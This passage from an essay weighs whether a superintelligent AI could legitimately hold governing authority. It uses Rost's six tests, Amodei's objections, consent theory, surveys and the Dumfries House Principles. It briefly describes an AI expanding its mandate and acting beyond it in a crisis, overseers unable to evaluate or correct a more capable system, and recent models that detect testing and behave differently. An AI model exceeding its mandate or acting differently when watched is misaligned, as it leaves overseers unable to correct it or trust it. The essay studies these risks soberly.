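The argument is stronger because a voter who rejects the AI, unlike a patient who refuses treatment, also risks the lives of children and of people who voted to accept it. Philosophers such as Richard Arneson hold that a right to rule can be justified only by the good that the rule does. On this view, people should replace democracy if they find a system that does more good.

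The first step is true only if the AI saves more lives as a ruler than as an adviser. Suppose that in one country an AI with final authority would save 1,000 lives a year, and an AI that only gave advice would save 900, because people would sometimes wrongly reject it. Human authority would then lead to 100 more deaths a year, not 1,000, which adds up to 5,000 over 50 years. If there were a 1 per cent chance that an AI nobody could remove would go wrong in that time and kill a million people, the expected loss from handing over authority would be 10,000 lives. Keeping the final word with people would save more lives in expectation at any risk above half a per cent.

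Supporters can reply that the AI would first have to show that it was safe. This is the second step, and the weakest. Rost calls the appeal to good results the strongest defence of AI rule, but finds a regress in it. People need independent measures of what is good to judge the results, and they may need abilities that only the AI has to know whether those measures are sound.

But if people could somehow rule out the danger, self-government alone would have to be worth 100 lives a year. That is a heavy loss to accept, though not an absurd one. If a rich country could save 100 lives a year by taking over a poorer neighbour's hospitals, most people would say it may send doctors but not annex the neighbour. If it could save 100,000, many would hesitate. Self-government seems to have great but limited weight.

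Amodei gives it more weight, since he would reject AI rule even if it led to better decisions. But he also thinks more independence for AI in some tasks "will save a lot of lives", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), so he accepts much of the first step and rejects the third. He earlier took a milder position, saying there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide worse, which implies that in others they should not.

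Amodei's comparison with autocracy has limits. Autocrats usually broke their promises of better government, enriched themselves and refused to give up power, whereas an AI might keep its promises and not seek wealth. His argument does not depend on broken promises, but it is much stronger against an AI that nobody can remove than against one whose authority lapses unless an assembly renews it, an arrangement that looks more like a very powerful central bank than a dictatorship.

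Amodei's critics doubt that Anthropic's plans fit his principles. Obsolete and other outlets cite an old company slide, released in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". One slide from several years ago is weak evidence of a plan. Obsolete makes a better argument when it complains that the public never got to vote on building the technology and would have refused. Amodei wants a combination of governments to oversee it because a single government could abuse it as easily as a company could. That fear is reasonable, but his proposal leaves him to judge which combination is right. None of this shows that his argument against AI rule is unsound, but a country that accepted such an AI would be adopting a system whose builders had never asked the public's permission.

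### Rost's six tests

Rost combines these theories, and others, into six tests that any AI in a governing role would have to pass. He applies them to a favourable case, in which a superintelligent AI holds authority in one defined field, such as checking compliance with treaties, and at least tries to do its job. National and local governments keep all other powers. People can override or dissolve the arrangement, which must be renewed regularly.

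| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Verdict on the superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for decisions? | Wisconsin judges may use a secret risk score only as advice | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does the ruler disclose, justify and face consequences? | Central banks publish minutes and testify to legislatures | Depends on technical progress |
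| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators served for at most six months | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control it? | Governments, parliament and courts check the European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels cannot? | National parliaments can object to draft EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |
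| Resilience | Does the rest of the system survive if it breaks? | Reforms after the 2008 crash added layers of supervision | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |

All the existing examples depend on what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough equality of understanding between rulers and ruled. Legislators have staff economists who can tell whether a central bank is missing its inflation target. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC, and his fellow citizens would have known if he had stayed on without cause. Political theorists seldom state this condition because human governments have always met it. Rost argues that theories built on this condition fail once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI independently.

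Rost thinks institutions might repair two of the four failures. Subsidiarity fails because an AI that does one job very well will be given others. Legislatures may add to its work one sensible law at a time. In a crisis it may act beyond its mandate and get approval afterwards. Its field may also have unclear boundaries, so that an AI in charge of water soon gets involved in farming and housing. Rost matches each danger with a remedy: a constitution that makes new delegations hard, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body that rules on the boundaries. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system, and several AIs that check one another might fix that. He sees no comparable repair for legitimacy and non-domination. Nobody has worked out what it would mean to justify a decision to people who cannot follow the justification, or to contest a ruler who outthinks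 them on every point.

His most original claim is that under an AI ruler, separate checks begin to fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders, so one weak check doesn't disable the others. But legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all require overseers who can understand, evaluate and contest what the ruler does. If the overseers can't understand the AI, all three fail at once.

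Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the six tests to six present-day arrangements, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary promises of AI companies. He rates each arrangement on every test, from strong to failing. Legitimacy and non-domination come under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. He also finds that secrecy takes a different form as systems get more capable. The sentencing tool COMPAS is a trade secret, so a court could solve the problem by forcing its maker to disclose the method. Disclosure does not solve the problem with some recent AI models, which detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

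### How far Rost's results hold

Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to sustain the usual checks, so the checks fail under a radical gap almost by definition. It is uncertain whether a particular AI would open such a gap, and it might do so in hydrology but not in setting school holidays. Rost's analysis is therefore more useful for identifying a warning sign than for predicting whether the checks will fail.

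The classification also has a weak point. He counts accountability among the failures that technical progress could fix, yet says it depends on the same missing understanding as legitimacy and non-domination, two failures he thinks no technique can fix. He concedes that the label may understate the problem. If accountability belongs with the other two, five tests fail instead of four.

Rost's own ratings of sentencing software complicate the claim that the checks fail together. COMPAS predicts reoffending barely better than untrained volunteers, so it has no great advantage over its overseers. Yet Rost rates it as strained on the same three tests of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, and as adequate on the other three. A trade secret was enough to weaken the three strained ones. This supports his view that these failures share a cause, but suggests that the cause is overseers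 losing access to how a system works as much as the system's superior intelligence, and that ordinary governments can already have this problem.

Another objection is that the tests come from democratic theory, so an AI was bound to fail them. Rost answers that existing institutions get varied results, which would not happen if the tests were rigged. But tests that distinguish between human institutions can still be unfair to a non-human one. Most governments would meet a requirement that human minds be able to follow their reasoning, for example, while the AI would not. Rost's better reply is to state the democratic commitments openly and ask, for each failure, whether the AI or the theory is at fault.

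Parents can have legitimate authority over children who don't understand it, but other adults can step in if the parents mistreat a child, and the child can judge them once she grows up. A court that appoints a guardian for someone with severe dementia can understand the guardian. In both cases, someone who understands about as much as the person in authority watches on behalf of the person who doesn't. A superintelligent AI might have no such watcher unless other AIs did the job.

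Rost wrote the tests and applied them, and he heads an organisation that works on the question. He acknowledges that nobody else has repeated his ratings and that six cases are too few to show causes. He also notes that the most capable models in his sample are subject to some of the weakest rules, so he cannot tell whether capability or weak rules produce the strain. For example, a highly capable system over which accountability and corrigibility stayed strong would, he says, count against his argument. His second paper includes one encouraging case, American regulation of AI medical devices, whose accountability he rates as strong. The Food and Drug Administration had cleared over 1,250 of these devices by early 2025, but none used generative AI, so the regulator had not yet faced the kind of system that worries him.

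By his standards, the model arrangement does worse than his favourable case, because its AI governs a whole country and leaves little to lower levels of government. Delegating authority in stages would bring it closer to that case, especially if the AI could take on each new field only after producing results that people could check.

### Who belongs to the community

Nearly every theory of legitimacy requires that some group of people be able to accept, control or choose their rulers. The assembly of 150 comes from the country's own population, but the AI's decisions would also affect people elsewhere. Suppose the river flows on into a neighbouring country. Of the ten million people upstream, 60 per cent want to dam it, while 95 per cent of the five million downstream object. The dam has majority support at home, but only 42 per cent support among everybody it affects. A vote can't settle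 which group's support should count, because people would first have to agree on who may vote.

One answer is to include everyone a decision affects, and another is to include everyone who has to obey it. The second gives the downstream farmers no vote, because the AI takes their water but does not give them orders. The first would give foreigners a say in almost everything a large country does. Governments usually avoid the problem with treaties, which leave each people its own rulers. Treaties would not solve the problem if one AI governed the whole world, and that AI would need the agreement of nations that disagree about what counts as agreement. For a single country, reserved seats or a right of appeal for people downstream would be a workable compromise.

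Future people cannot vote, and an authority that is hard to take back binds them most. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that laws should expire after about 19 years so that one generation would not rule the next. Letting the AI's mandate expire has a similar effect, if the later generation can still manage without the AI. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who can advise and criticise public bodies but not overrule them. A similar advocate before the assembly might help, though no one could check whether she had guessed correctly what unborn people would want.

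Minorities inside the country can vote and still lose every time. If the valley holds one citizen in 200, every fair election could leave it without water. An AI that faithfully served the majority would make this worse, because no tired officials or sympathetic judges would soften the result. Requiring each region's consent would protect the valley, but it would also let any region block a plan until the others met its demands. Basic entitlements that no majority can vote away, such as drinking water and compensation for a lost farm, seem fairer. Courts would have to enforce these entitlements against the AI, so judges would need to get their facts independently of it.

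### What consent could mean

A referendum approving the AI might settle whether the arrangement is legitimate. For the vote to count as consent, voters would have to know roughly what they were accepting, be able to refuse, and be able to change their minds later, which is the hardest condition to maintain. A campaign in which the AI argued its own case would undermine the first condition, because such systems are already so persuasive.

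Some philosophers thought that people consent to a government by staying in the country. In 1748 David Hume compared this to telling a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep that he accepts the captain's authority by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A country that has lost the engineers who could run its water supply is in the same position. Its people might vote every year to keep the AI, but the votes would show only that they did not want to lose their water.

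John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person cannot use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that justified letting him choose. Handing power to an AI irrevocably raises the same difficulty, and voters who agreed to it would also be giving up other people's freedom. Agreeing to a revocable mandate avoids this problem, which is another reason to keep the means of revoking it in working order.

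Surveys show less support for AI rule than some headlines suggest, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2019 researchers at IE University in Spain found that about one in four people in eight European countries would let an AI make important decisions about running their country. Two years later they asked whether to cut the number of national politicians and give those seats to an AI, and 51 per cent of Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent in Britain were against. The second question also let people vote against politicians, so dislike of their parliament probably explains part of the difference. Both surveys came before most people had used a chatbot.

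American opinion on building the technology looks more cautious. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against rushed development, 64 per cent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. That partly supports Obsolete's claim that people would not vote for the project, but many of the 64 per cent would accept it once it was proven safe and controllable. A majority in a poll does not give anyone a right to rule, and none of these surveys covered an AI with human overseers. They also recorded quick answers, which might change after a few weekends of study.

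### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, arranged confidential talks afterwards. These led to the latest attempt to state common ground, the ten Dumfries House Principles on AI, published on 4 December with backing from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents them as a way of "ensuring humanity is the author of the human story", not as a system of regulation.

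Two of the ten principles bear directly on the right to govern. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding* (2026) gives their headings as "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable" and "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". Under the second, people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the gravest decisions about health, justice, education and security.

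These headings settle less about authority than they seem to. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* takes them to mean that humans must always be in control, but a person can be accountable without being in control. A minister could be accountable for all of an AI's decisions without having made any of them, and would be in the same position as the safety operator in Uber's car. A right to appeal to a human is a stronger safeguard, if that person has the time and knowledge to reach a different verdict. The rule that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which The National quotes, would put some of the blame on the people who built the system.

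According to Thesis9, the principles carry no penalties and nobody checks whether companies follow them, though campaigners can now quote them at a company that removes the option to appeal to a human. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed them but said that AI companies could not go on acting as if they alone decided what happens. The drafting had the same weakness, since the companies helped to write the principles in private and the public had no vote.

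*King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports the King's promise at the launch that "the decisions will remain ours". The British monarchy is one possible model for keeping that promise. Monarchs once governed, but now have what Walter Bagehot described in 1867 as the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. An AI with only those three rights could give the country most of its knowledge without claiming any authority over it. The arrangement works for a king partly because prime ministers feel free to ignore him. Ministers might not feel free to ignore an AI again after ignoring its warning about a reservoir and seeing the dam fail.
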